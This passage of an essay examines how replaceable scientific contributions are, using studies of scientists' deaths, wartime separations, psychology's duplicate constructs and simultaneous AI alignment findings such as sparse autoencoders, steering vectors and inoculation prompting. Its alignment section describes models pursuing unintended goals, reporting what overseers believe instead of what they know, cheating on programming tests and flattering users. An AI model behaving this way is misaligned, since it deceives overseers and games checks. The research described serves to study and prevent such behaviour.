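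After a star scientist died, the star's former coauthors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Coauthors had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the total rose by 5 percent, though that estimate is imprecise. These counts exclude the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so they don't show that others made up for the papers the star would have written.

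The 20.7 percent fall is much larger than the 8.2 percent fall in *Superstar Extinction*. The samples differ, but the main reason is probably that the 20.7 percent figure covers only coauthors' papers in the star's subfield, while the 8.2 percent figure covers their papers on every topic. If so, many coauthors changed topics instead of stopping work.

Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established competitors. This fits poorly with Merton's claim that singletons are forestalled multiples, because rivals close behind the star should have been the first to benefit. They may have benefited without publishing more papers, though, by reaching results that the star would otherwise have reached first.

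The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on different and more recent research. The number of their papers that cited none of the subfield's earlier work rose by about 14 percent, while the number that cited some of it didn't increase. The new work was also unusually influential. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1 percent by citations rose by 38 percent, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed.

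So other people took up the dead scientists' questions, though probably not with the ideas those scientists would have used. Whether this counts as replacing them depends on how specifically one describes their contributions. Much of the new work might pass Li and colleagues' loose test of functional equivalence but would probably fail a stricter one.

Outsiders seem to have stayed away while the star was alive. Few stars could have kept them out directly, since only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel in their last five years and only three had edited a journal. But the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars and by only about 4 percent after the deaths of the others. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leading figure.

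The waiting-time arithmetic leaves out any such effect. If star scientists deter rivals, counts of duplicates made during the stars' lifetimes will make the stars look harder to replace than they are.

The newcomers didn't publish more papers in total, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Some results in those subfields presumably came later or not at all.

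### Dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) traced the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938. Some departments lost nobody, while others lost more than half their staff. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and 9 of its 21 physicists, but none of its chemists.

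| | Physics | Chemistry | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists dismissed in 1933–34 | 39 (13.6%) | 61 (13.1%) | 41 (18.3%) |
| Their share of the subject's output, weighted by citations | 39% | 19% | 47% |
| Papers with more than one author | 33% | 76% | 11% |
| Fall in output after losing an average coauthor | 13% | 16.5% | Too few cases |
| Largest fall among local colleagues consistent with the data | 0.3% | 3% | 16% |

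The last row is for an average department that loses one leading scientist, meaning a Nobel laureate in physics or chemistry, or one of the 20 most cited mathematicians. Waldinger found that the colleagues who stayed published about as much as scientists in departments with no dismissals, even when he looked only at people with the same specialty. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger 2012), reports the same result.

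The results look similar in all three subjects, but the evidence for mathematics is much weaker. In physics the data rule out almost any loss, whereas in mathematics colleagues could have lost up to 16 percent of their output without the study detecting it. The physics figures, however, leave out the *Zeitschrift für Physik*, one of the field's main journals, because the database lacks its articles after 1927.

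Colleagues in the same department seldom wrote papers together, which may be why they managed without one another. Losing a coauthor, who often worked at another university, reduced a scientist's output by 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry. Output still fell when Waldinger excluded papers written with the dismissed scientist. Only one mathematician who stayed had lost a coauthor, so the study can't show whether mathematicians depend on their collaborators in the same way.

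Unlike the American life scientists, German scientists suffered only if they had published with the lost coauthor within the previous four years. Physicists who lost a productive coauthor seem to have recovered after a few years. These findings fit losing a working partner better than losing a lasting source of ideas.

Whole departments recovered less easily. Waldinger (2016, *Bombs, brains, and science*) compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its facilities temporarily lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations. This is compatible with the earlier finding about colleagues, because a department's output can stay low when it fails to fill its empty posts with equally productive people.

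The bombing results also suggest that ordinary laboratories are easier to replace than the people in them. They are weaker evidence about unique equipment, such as Leiden's helium plant.

Clarivate, a company that sells research data, describes an earlier study in which Waldinger found that younger mathematicians suffered when their professors left. Established mathematicians were less vulnerable, presumably because they had already learned much of what those professors could teach them.

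None of this shows how long others would have taken to make the dismissed scientists' own discoveries, because the dismissals didn't remove these scientists from science as a whole. Most of them left Germany, and the largest group eventually settled in the United States, where many could continue their research.

### The First World War

A war can separate two groups of scientists without removing anyone. Clancy reports that after 1914, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped until well after the war. The Allied countries then boycotted scientists from Germany and its allies. The share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 percent.

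*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) also measured whether research on the two sides drifted apart. The researchers translated paper titles into English, reduced the words to their stems, and grouped them into topics with a statistical method. They then compared each paper with the five most similar titles from various groups of countries. Before the war, the closest matches from the other side were about as similar as those from the paper's own country. From 1914, the other side's matches grew less similar every year until the war ended. The drift then stopped, but the two sides never fully converged again.

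Scientists could have read enemy papers but refused to cite them, which would have made their work less independent than it looked. Iaria and Waldinger tested for this in *International Knowledge Flows* (2015), an earlier version of the research, and concluded that the fall in citations reflected a real loss of knowledge, not discrimination.

The drift is evidence against a strong version of the ripeness view. Scientists on both sides began the war with much the same published knowledge. If that knowledge had determined what came next, their research should have stayed similar for at least a few years. The earlier similarity must have come partly from reading and answering one another's papers.

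Scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad also became less productive than those who had relied on leading research from their own country. They introduced fewer new scientific words, and fewer of their new words later appeared in patents. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of research as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

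This may be better evidence about replaceability than the drift in titles. If scientists could easily have rediscovered the results they couldn't read, losing access would have mattered little. The comparison also accounts for wartime hardships that affected everyone in a country, such as staff shortages. But it covers a fairly short period, so it doesn't show that scientists would have gone decades without rediscovering those results.

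Russia's invasion of Ukraine has created a new division between the two countries' scientists. Ganguli and Waldinger's *War and Science in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers and collaborated with Russian scientists over 40 percent less. About 5 percent of the most prolific Ukrainian scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22 percent of top universities had suffered physical damage. Because these changes happened together, it will be hard to isolate the effect of losing contact with Russian research.

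### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly separate for decades. Borjas and Doran studied what happened to American mathematicians after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Clancy uses examples from their 2012 paper to show how far the two communities had diverged.

From the 1930s Andrei Kolmogorov produced important results in probability, and over the next four decades he attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians to Moscow State University. One of them, Vladimir Arnold, solved the thirteenth of the problems David Hilbert had posed in 1900, and then founded a new field, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than one would expect from their numbers.

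Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When he asked a Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Diaconis called it "a whole new world I had access to". American mathematicians also began citing Soviet papers much more often once Soviet mathematicians were no longer isolated.

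These examples have the opposite bias to the lists of famous multiples. People remember the Soviet results that astonished them and have little reason to mention those that Americans had already proved. At least one celebrated result, the Cook-Levin theorem, was proved on both sides of the divide.

If the annual chance of independent discovery were 2 to 3 percent, most Soviet results from the previous twenty years should have been new to Americans. Clancy doubts that the gap was so large, because the number of papers and citations didn't change much after the Soviet Union collapsed. But those totals could have stayed the same even if many results were new, because journals and universities have room for only so much mathematics and Soviet results may have displaced other work.

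### Could they not find it, or did they not look?

When groups of scientists are cut off from each other and their research drifts apart, this suggests that their contributions are hard to replace, because capable people on one side did not produce much of what the other side did. But they may have been able to produce it and chosen to work on something else.

Suppose two communities could each solve any of a thousand open problems, but each has only enough people to solve a hundred. If they choose at random, they will have about ten solutions in common. Each side will lack about 90 of the other's results, although it could have produced any of them. Comparing their papers therefore will not show whether each side could have solved the other's problems.

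The paper titles from the First World War aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they mostly show what people chose to study. The war may have changed those choices, if governments on each side directed scientists to different military problems. Papers with similar titles can also have different results.

Kolmogorov attracted students to certain subjects and taught them how to work on those subjects, so his influence probably worked through both choice and ability. Diaconis had already chosen his problem and spent years looking for help with it, so in his case Americans seem to have lacked the means. Although this is only one case, his search is better evidence of low replaceability than a difference in topics, which could reflect choice alone.

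The reason nobody else has solved a problem may not matter for estimating how long the solution would have been delayed, since even an easy problem stays unsolved if nobody attempts it. The reason does affect what would shorten the delay. Telling people the question may be enough if they haven't looked at it, as it was for Clifford Cocks at GCHQ, but if they lack the methods, someone has to teach them.

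### Skills, topics and ideas

None of these economists sorted the missing work into findings, techniques, theorems and concepts, so their studies offer only indirect evidence of which kinds are hardest to replace.

The best evidence for lost skills comes from mathematics. Young German mathematicians suffered when their professors left, and Americans had no equivalent of Kolmogorov's school. This fits Whitty's suggestion that only small circles can use some advanced methods. If such a circle disappears, theorems that depend on its methods may go unproved until someone else learns them, even when the conjectures are public. Established scientists depended less on any one person's skills, and American life scientists who lost a frequent coauthor appear to have found others to work with.

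Topics survived the death of one leading scientist fairly well because outsiders began working on them. They survived less well when whole communities lost contact, perhaps because so many people changed direction together. A data-driven finding about a known target may therefore be easy to replace when one researcher dies, but harder when everyone interested in it is across a border.

Azoulay and colleagues expect the pattern to vary with how people work. Insiders who already have access to scarce, specialised equipment will probably take over in fields that need it. Newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups, such as pure mathematics. Within medicine, subfields that rely heavily on clinical trials, which need a large organisation to run, changed about as much after a death as other subfields, although the estimates are imprecise.

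Ideas seem the hardest to replace exactly. Coauthors who shared the star's topic lost the most, and the outsiders who later took up that topic brought ideas from other fields, mostly to answer questions that biologists already recognised. Azoulay and colleagues chose biomedical research partly because its members have shared a basic framework since the rise of molecular biology. Outsiders could take up a dead scientist's questions because the scientist had already published papers about them. If a scientist dies before posing a new question, outsiders have no subfield to enter, and economists won't know that any papers are missing.

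## Fields without an agreed framework

The outsiders who took up dead biologists' topics shared a basic framework with them, so they could tell which questions were worth answering. In some fields, researchers disagree about which problems matter, which methods to trust and what the main terms mean. Historians call such a field *pre-paradigmatic*, and some people who work on AI alignment describe their field that way. There are equally good arguments for expecting unusually few or unusually many duplicates in such a field.

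### Before the first paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of his 1962 book on scientific revolutions, Thomas Kuhn used the word *paradigm* for an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model for further research. Newton's *Opticks* was one for eighteenth-century physicists who studied light. According to another chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, a paradigm also helps scientists choose problems they can assume are solvable, and they tend to dismiss other problems as unscientific or not worth the time.

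Before Newton, people who studied light had no agreed model. Some thought that objects give off particles, others that light is a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and others that something comes out of the eye. No writer could take any common belief for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which observations to explain. Kuhn thought that most sciences had begun like this. His exceptions included mathematics and astronomy, whose first paradigms date from prehistory, and he left open which parts of social science had yet acquired a paradigm.

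### Fewer duplicates or more?

Fields without an agreed framework should have few duplicates, because researchers who choose their problems freely will rarely choose the same one. Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, took the frequent appearance of a discovery in several laboratories at once as a sign of how strongly tradition guides settled sciences. Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, note that physical scientists broadly share lists of unsolved problems, while social scientists agree less about which questions most need answers.

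But people who share no vocabulary or literature also have trouble finding one another's work. Researchers in a settled field know to stop pursuing a result when a rival publishes it, but those in an unsettled field may never learn of the publication and could keep reinventing the same simple ideas under new names for decades.

These predictions are more compatible than they look, as an example with invented numbers shows.

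| | Settled field | Unsettled field |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of independent discovery | 20% | 1% |
| Time until news of the first discovery reaches everyone | 6 months | 30 years |
| Chance of a duplicate in that time | 11% | 26% |
| Mean wait if the finder had never lived | 5 years | 100 years |

The unsettled field has more than twice as many duplicates as the settled one, yet its discoveries are far harder to replace. Most of its duplicates would be late rediscoveries, while all of those in the settled field would be made at almost the same time.

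### Electricity before Franklin

Kuhn's main example was electrical research in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories of electricity as important experimenters. Some thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound. Others treated attraction and repulsion as equally basic. A third group thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors, which helped explain conduction but not many cases of attraction and repulsion. Benjamin Franklin and his immediate successors produced the first theory that explained nearly all of these effects.

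During this period, when the study of electricity had no paradigm, two people independently invented the Leyden jar, the first device for storing electric charge, about three months apart. Linda Hall Library's *Ewald Jürgen von Kleist* (2020) dates Kleist's invention to 11 October 1745. Kleist, the dean of a cathedral in Pomerania, put water in a medicine bottle, stuck a nail into it and held the nail to a machine that generated static electricity. He got a nasty shock when he touched the nail. Petrus van Musschenbroek, in Leiden, did much the same with a jar and a metal rod, which Ashworth's *Pieter van Musschenbroek* dates to shortly before 20 January 1746.

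This near tie seems to contradict the prediction that unsettled fields have few duplicates, but it would be expected if duplication depends on people sharing a problem. A school within a field can share one even when the whole field does not. People who believed that electricity was a fluid had an obvious reason to try to bottle it. Kuhn wrote that a number of men in this school tried to do so, and he thought that someone exploring nature at random might never have found the Leyden jar.

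The independent inventors of the Leyden jar each produced a bottle that gave shocks, without understanding how it worked. Kuhn points out that electricians still had to learn that the jar needs a conducting layer on the outside as well as the inside, and that it doesn't store a fluid. The device took shape gradually, and Franklin did many of the experiments that shaped it. As in other cases, people duplicated a technique more completely than the theory that explained it.

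Kleist's result also spread badly. The University of Flensburg's *Leyden Jars* reports that the German experimenters he wrote to could not at first reproduce it. The usual explanation is that he didn't tell them to hold the bottle in one hand while charging it, because he didn't know that this mattered. Some historians now doubt this, since people who have rebuilt the apparatus have got strong shocks without grounding it. Musschenbroek described his experiment in a letter to Paris, and experimenters all over Europe were soon repeating it. They would have learned of the jar at about the same time if Kleist had never made his, but without Musschenbroek they might have waited until one of Kleist's correspondents got it to work.

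Most of the early electricians read one another's work, so they are a poor test of the other prediction, that people reinvent ideas because they can't find each other's work. Even so, their theories were only loosely similar. They disagreed about what to explain, and this affected what they wrote down. Almost none of the early surveys of electricity mention that chaff, after flying to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the effect seemed mechanical rather than electrical. Many people may have noticed it independently without recording it.

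Once electricians had Franklin's framework, they expected many of the same results. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb later measured how electrical attraction weakens with distance, and several contemporaries had predicted his answer. Earlier experimenters had tried to measure the attraction with pan balances, but their results were neither consistent nor simple, and few people paid attention. The predictions show that several people were now thinking about the same question and expecting the same answer, though not that Coulomb had rivals in making the measurement.

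### One construct, several names

Psychologists can more easily test whether people reinvent ideas under new names, because they usually write down exactly how they measure a concept. They call a quality such as conscientiousness a *construct* and measure it with a *scale*, a set of statements that people rate. Using two names for one construct is called a *jangle fallacy*, and using one name for different constructs is called a *jingle fallacy*. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) illustrates the jangle fallacy with "grit" and "conscientiousness", since the statement "I finish whatever I begin" could measure either.

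The terms are themselves used inconsistently. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026), which credits "jangle fallacy" to a 1927 work by Kelley, applies it to results that accumulate under a shared name although the underlying variables differ. Wulff and Mata would call that a jingle.

Wulff and Mata cite an analysis of the American Psychological Association's database of tests that found more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures, which leaves plenty of room for overlap. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, found that psychologists use most measures only once or twice and show no tendency to settle on common ones over time. One reason is that a suitable existing measure is hard to find in such a large and fragmented literature. Another is that researchers like to promote their own brands.

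*Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) measures the overlap directly by comparing 459 personality scales that together use 277 names for constructs. Wulff and Mata used a language model to turn each of the scales' 4,452 statements into a vector representing its meaning, then averaged the vectors of each scale's statements to get a vector for the scale. They also made vectors for the names. Comparing the two kinds of vectors across pairs of scales, they found 164 candidate jangles, which have very similar content but dissimilar names, and 340 candidate jingles, which have similar names but dissimilar content.

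These totals depend on the cut-off for similarity. Wulff and Mata assumed that at most about 100 distinct personality constructs exist, and so treated the most similar 1 percent of pairs as measuring the same thing. The 459 scales form 105,111 possible pairs, so about 1,050 would count as the same whatever the scales contained. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) calls the cut-off largely arbitrary, and Wulff and Mata say that the number of fallacies changes with it, though the ratio of jingles to jangles stays similar.

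The share of matching pairs with dissimilar names is more informative, at about 16 percent (164 out of 1,050). Wulff and Mata counted the bottom 80 percent of name pairs as dissimilar, so if psychologists had named their scales at random, the share would have been about 80 percent. Scales with matching content usually have similar names, but a search by name would still miss some duplicates. It would also turn up many false ones. Elson and colleagues found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale".

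The two scales in a jangle may not have been developed independently. All the scales in this collection draw on one public pool of statements, and the two scales in a jangle shared an average of 3.8 statements out of a possible 9.7. Only seven of the 164 pairs had no statements in common. Wulff and Mata didn't investigate who had read whose work, so their count doesn't show how many pairs came from people working independently.

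Similar wording can also mislead. *What are we really measuring?* argues that scales may overlap because people phrase statements in conventional ways, not because the psychology is the same. Wulff and Mata tested their model's predictions of how strongly scales would be related, using questionnaires it hadn't seen in training. The predictions correlated at about 0.63 with the relations in people's actual answers, which makes them useful but far from exact.

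### Rude colleagues and abusive bosses

Some overlapping constructs appear to have arisen separately. In *Read My Lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2025) study industrial and organizational psychology, where the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013. Around 2000, different teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining". The questionnaires for all three include statements about social isolation, as do those for bullying and ostracism. Bowling and colleagues suggest that a cultural shift towards informality may have drawn several teams to workplace mistreatment at once, and that the teams probably didn't know of each other's work.

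If so, these are near ties in an unsettled field, like the Leyden jar, and the people involved again shared a topic. But Bowling and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. The later teams could have known about "interpersonal conflict", an older construct that had covered much of the same ground since the 1980s. They also had a motive to choose new names, because a paper that introduces a construct may receive hundreds or thousands of citations.

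Measurement error helps such duplicates survive. If two scales have a true correlation *r*, and their reliabilities (the share of the variation in scores that isn't error) are *a* and *b*, the correlation that researchers observe is on average

*r* × √(*a* × *b*).

If two scales measure exactly the same thing, so that their true correlation *r* is 1, and each has a reliability of 0.8, their scores will correlate at only 0.8. Someone who ignores measurement error may then conclude that the constructs are related but distinct. People's general habits in answering questionnaires can also lead to the opposite mistake by making different constructs look alike.

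Psychologists have sometimes merged duplicate constructs. Bowling and colleagues list ten older constructs that later became part of conscientiousness, including "will to achieve", "dependability", "prudence" and "self-control". Many psychologists had evidently come close to the same idea over several decades, though perhaps not independently. More often, the overlapping constructs all remain in use. *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education* observes that researchers rarely settle which one is best, because each usually has some evidence in its favour. Palaeontologists could resolve a duplicate more easily because they had fossils to examine. They decided that the dinosaur they had named *Dracorex hogwartsia* was a young *Pachycephalosaurus*.

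### Why citations miss these duplicates

Most ways of finding duplicates through citations require someone to have noticed both papers. Suppose two papers introduce the same idea under different names to separate audiences, and each gets 100 citations. If 1 percent of the papers that cite one also cite the other, only one paper cites both. Bikard's list of idea twins included only pairs cited together by at least three papers, so it would omit this pair. The embedding disruptiveness measure would probably miss it too, because different research follows each paper. A search for shared new words would necessarily miss it, because the two papers use different names for the idea.

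Citation studies should miss the most duplicates where researchers read each other least, so they could find fewer in an unsettled field than in physics even if the unsettled field had more. No one seems to have measured how many they miss. A researcher could start with Wulff and Mata's jangles (scales that measure the same thing under different names), trace the papers that introduced each scale, and count how often later papers cite both. Checking what each scale's creators had read would also show how many of the pairs were independent.

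### What is hardest to replace

In a field without an agreed framework, the most replaceable contributions seem to be simple ideas and devices that a school's beliefs or a popular topic suggest to many people. For example, several early researchers who thought electricity was a fluid tried to store it in a bottle, and many psychologists noticed that some people are more dependable than others.

Detailed theories were much less likely to have duplicates, since nearly every important electrician had a different one. Losing one might not have mattered much, because later electricians dropped most of these theories. Franklin's theory mattered far more, but it may have been easier to replace. William Watson proposed a similar single-fluid theory in London at about the same time. The Leyden jar had given electricians a striking effect to explain, and more than one was close to explaining it.

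New questions are probably the hardest to replace, though the evidence is indirect. Kedrick and colleagues mapped links between concepts in 34 million papers and looked for papers that opened a gap, meaning that they joined two concepts but left an unexplored area between them. Fewer than 1 percent did, including Leonard Adleman's 1994 paper showing that DNA can be used to solve a mathematical problem. Papers that opened gaps received fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over twenty, which suggests that few people were ready to take up the new questions at once. Gaps also stayed open longer in slow-moving fields such as history and art than in medicine or computer science. But Kedrick and colleagues didn't check whether anyone else was about to open the same gap, and a question that attracts little interest at first may still have occurred to someone else.

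This is weak evidence for ranking kinds of contributions by how often they are independently duplicated. The electrical case is a single invention. Most of the overlaps in psychology are between questionnaires, and nobody has checked whether these were developed independently. Neither source gives an annual probability of independent discovery.

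## Conceptual work in AI alignment

Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, has often tried to pose new questions. The field is recent enough that many of its early drafts and forum posts survive online. Conceptual work in alignment tries to establish what could go wrong, what words such as "goal" or "knowledge" should mean, or what a solution would have to achieve. People have often done this work years before any AI system clearly showed the problem.

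In 2019, for example, Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked what happens when training produces a model with goals of its own. Training selects models by their results. Suppose a model is trained on mazes whose exits are all green. A model that seeks exits and one that seeks green things will score equally well, and they will behave differently only in a maze with a red exit. A model could therefore do well throughout training and still pursue something its developers didn't intend.

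In 2021 the Alignment Research Center posed another problem, *eliciting latent knowledge*. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system may know that the diamond is gone, while people watching the video think it is safe. If people train the system by rewarding answers that look right to them, it may learn to report what they would believe rather than what it knows. The problem is to find a training method that reliably gets the system to report what it knows.

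### Is the field still unsettled?

*Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, reports that people often call AI alignment pre-paradigmatic, but adds that alignment researchers largely agree on a cluster of problems that need a paradigm. If so, they already share a problem, which is one of the conditions for duplication, at least when they describe their problems broadly.

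Some researchers think that parts of the field are more settled than the rest, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, and scalable oversight, which studies how to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. Recent papers on interpretability partly support them, though researchers can evidently agree on a tool before they agree on how to tell whether it works. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) describes the sparse autoencoder as a popular tool, but finds that the usual measures of its quality are broadly similar for trained networks and for networks with random settings, which have learned nothing.

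*What just happened?* argues that a "pragmatic alignment" paradigm helped the three leading AI companies push towards more powerful systems in the name of safety. The paradigm it describes is a shared approach, which may be looser than what Kuhn meant by the term. Alignment seems to have both settled and unsettled areas, so one would expect nearly simultaneous discoveries in some and late rediscoveries in others.

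### Sparse autoencoders

A language model's internal units, called neurons, take on numerical values called activations as the model processes text. Single neurons are hard to interpret. For example, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. An earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), argued that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. It suggested several ways to separate the features, including looking for a large set of directions of which only a few are active at a time.

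A sparse autoencoder does this by rewriting each list of activations **x** as

**x**′ = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction for one feature, and each *f*, which is never negative, measures how active that feature is. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

|**x** − **x**′|² + *α* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and *α* sets the balance between them.

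In December 2022, three researchers at the company Conjecture tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* reports that the method recovered those features and that they released the result early so that others could build on it. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied the method to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues published their own results on 4 October, after training sparse autoencoders on activations from 8 billion data points.

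Bricken and colleagues call the work of Cunningham's group a parallel investigation, and both groups were responding to Anthropic's 2022 paper. Like the two supernova teams, they knew about each other, and they were in contact. Trenton Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report and, according to *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, had also replicated it. Another Anthropic author, Adam Jermyn, gave feedback on a draft by Cunningham's group. Lee Sharkey co-wrote both Conjecture's report and Cunningham's paper, so those two papers aren't independent of each other.

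Conjecture's report came about ten months before Anthropic's paper. In that time, it led to several replications and motivated the work of Cunningham's group. It probably also helped Anthropic get its result sooner, since Bricken and colleagues credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. But Anthropic had already proposed the general approach in 2022, so it would probably have tried sparse autoencoders soon anyway.

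The technique was older. *Position* (2025), a paper on how best to use sparse autoencoders, traces them to 2011 work on images, and Yun and colleagues applied a closely related method to a language model in 2021. The idea of superposition was new, and it gave people a reason to look for more features than there are neurons. After one team published that idea, at least two tried the same method, much as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman looked for a cipher after reading Diffie and Hellman.

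The groups also duplicated some findings. Bricken and colleagues found features that respond to German text and to words in title case, similar to those a member of the other group had found in a different model. Such overlap is expected when two teams apply the same method to similar models.

### Steering vectors

In May 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues posted a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, give the full account. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and record the activations **h**₊ and **h**₋ at one layer. When the model later processes other text, they change its activations at that layer from **h** to

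**h** + *c* × (**h**₊ − **h**₋),

where *c* sets the strength. With a vector for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90 percent of the model's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 percent without it.

Less than a month after that post, Li, Patel and colleagues at Harvard published a similar method in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). They found the parts of a model whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted those activations in the truthful direction. On a test built around common misconceptions, this raised one model's truthfulness from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

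Turner and colleagues write that Li's group at Harvard developed its method independently, while Li's group cites Turner's work as earlier research. Both can be right, since Li's group had presumably done most of its experiments before Turner's post appeared. Huang's search would have excluded this pair as dependent.

The two methods are only roughly similar. Turner's needs as few as two prompts and was used for topics and sentiment, while Li's needs at least 40 labelled examples and was used for truthfulness. Earlier researchers had also added vectors to activations, including a "smile" vector for image generators in 2016 and steering vectors found by repeated adjustment in 2022. Turner's main simplification was to calculate the vector directly from a pair of prompts.

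Later in 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues introduced "representation engineering". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats this and Turner's "activation engineering" as two names for one approach, the kind of duplicate naming that psychologists call a "jangle". Turner and colleagues say that Zou's work followed theirs, so the second name isn't evidence of another independent discovery.

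Turner's lead of a few weeks probably made little practical difference. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AxBench, a large shared benchmark, existing steering methods often did worse than simply asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt. It presents its own, more complicated method as the first learned one to beat prompting consistently. The early work may have mattered more as evidence that models represent ideas such as truth or sentiment as directions.

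### Inoculation prompting

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in other contexts, for example by expressing hostility to humans. They called this *emergent misalignment*. That October two groups published the same remedy in papers whose titles both begin with *Inoculation Prompting*.

The remedy is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. If the training data contain insecure code, researchers add an instruction to produce insecure code, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Inoculation Prompting* that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In one demonstration, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added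 "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings, including one in which a model learned to cheat on programming tests. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, but small changes in wording mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better against flattery than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A group that happened to choose the second wording might have concluded that the idea was poor and published nothing.

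There is unusually direct evidence that the two groups worked independently. Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgments that they discovered Tan's group was testing the same idea, and that Daniel Tan then suggested the name. If the two groups had not found each other before publishing, the method might well have had two names.

The groups were connected, however. Samuel Marks, an author of Wichers's paper, gave feedback on Tan's. Both papers describe a third project, led by Ariana Azarbal, as similar concurrent work, but Azarbal and Wichers are each authors of the other's paper, so there were at most two independent groups. Tan had also worked on the original discovery of emergent misalignment. Earlier in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues had applied the same counterintuitive idea using vectors, preventing unwanted traits by steering a model *towards* them during training. Tan and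 colleagues credit them with showing that a prompt-based version could work in principle.

Neither October paper had a meaningful lead. Researchers took up the method within months. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) develops an alternative and reports that inoculation prompts often fail to draw out the unwanted trait before training, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the behaviour becomes less common by default, but prompts can still bring it back, especially if they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that suppressed traits were fairly easy to bring back.

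### Programs that read each other's source code

These three methods came from people who read much of the same research. The same idea can also arise in communities that hardly read one another, as happened with one approach to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. In the version with programs, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. One program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one.

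Two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if each acts through a program that can read the other's code. J. V. Howard published this idea in 1988, and in 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory called *program equilibrium*. Around 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where much early alignment research appeared, worked out much the same idea while thinking about how advanced AI systems might cooperate. In 2012 one of them, Vladimir Slepnev, told the forum that game theorists had already studied it.

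The forum's version was therefore a rediscovery, about five years after Tennenholtz and two decades after Howard. The forum's contributors hadn't known about the earlier papers, so the papers saved them no work. The rediscovery was still useful, because several people connected with the forum went on to design programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate. This works even if the two programs have different code.

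### Apparent singletons

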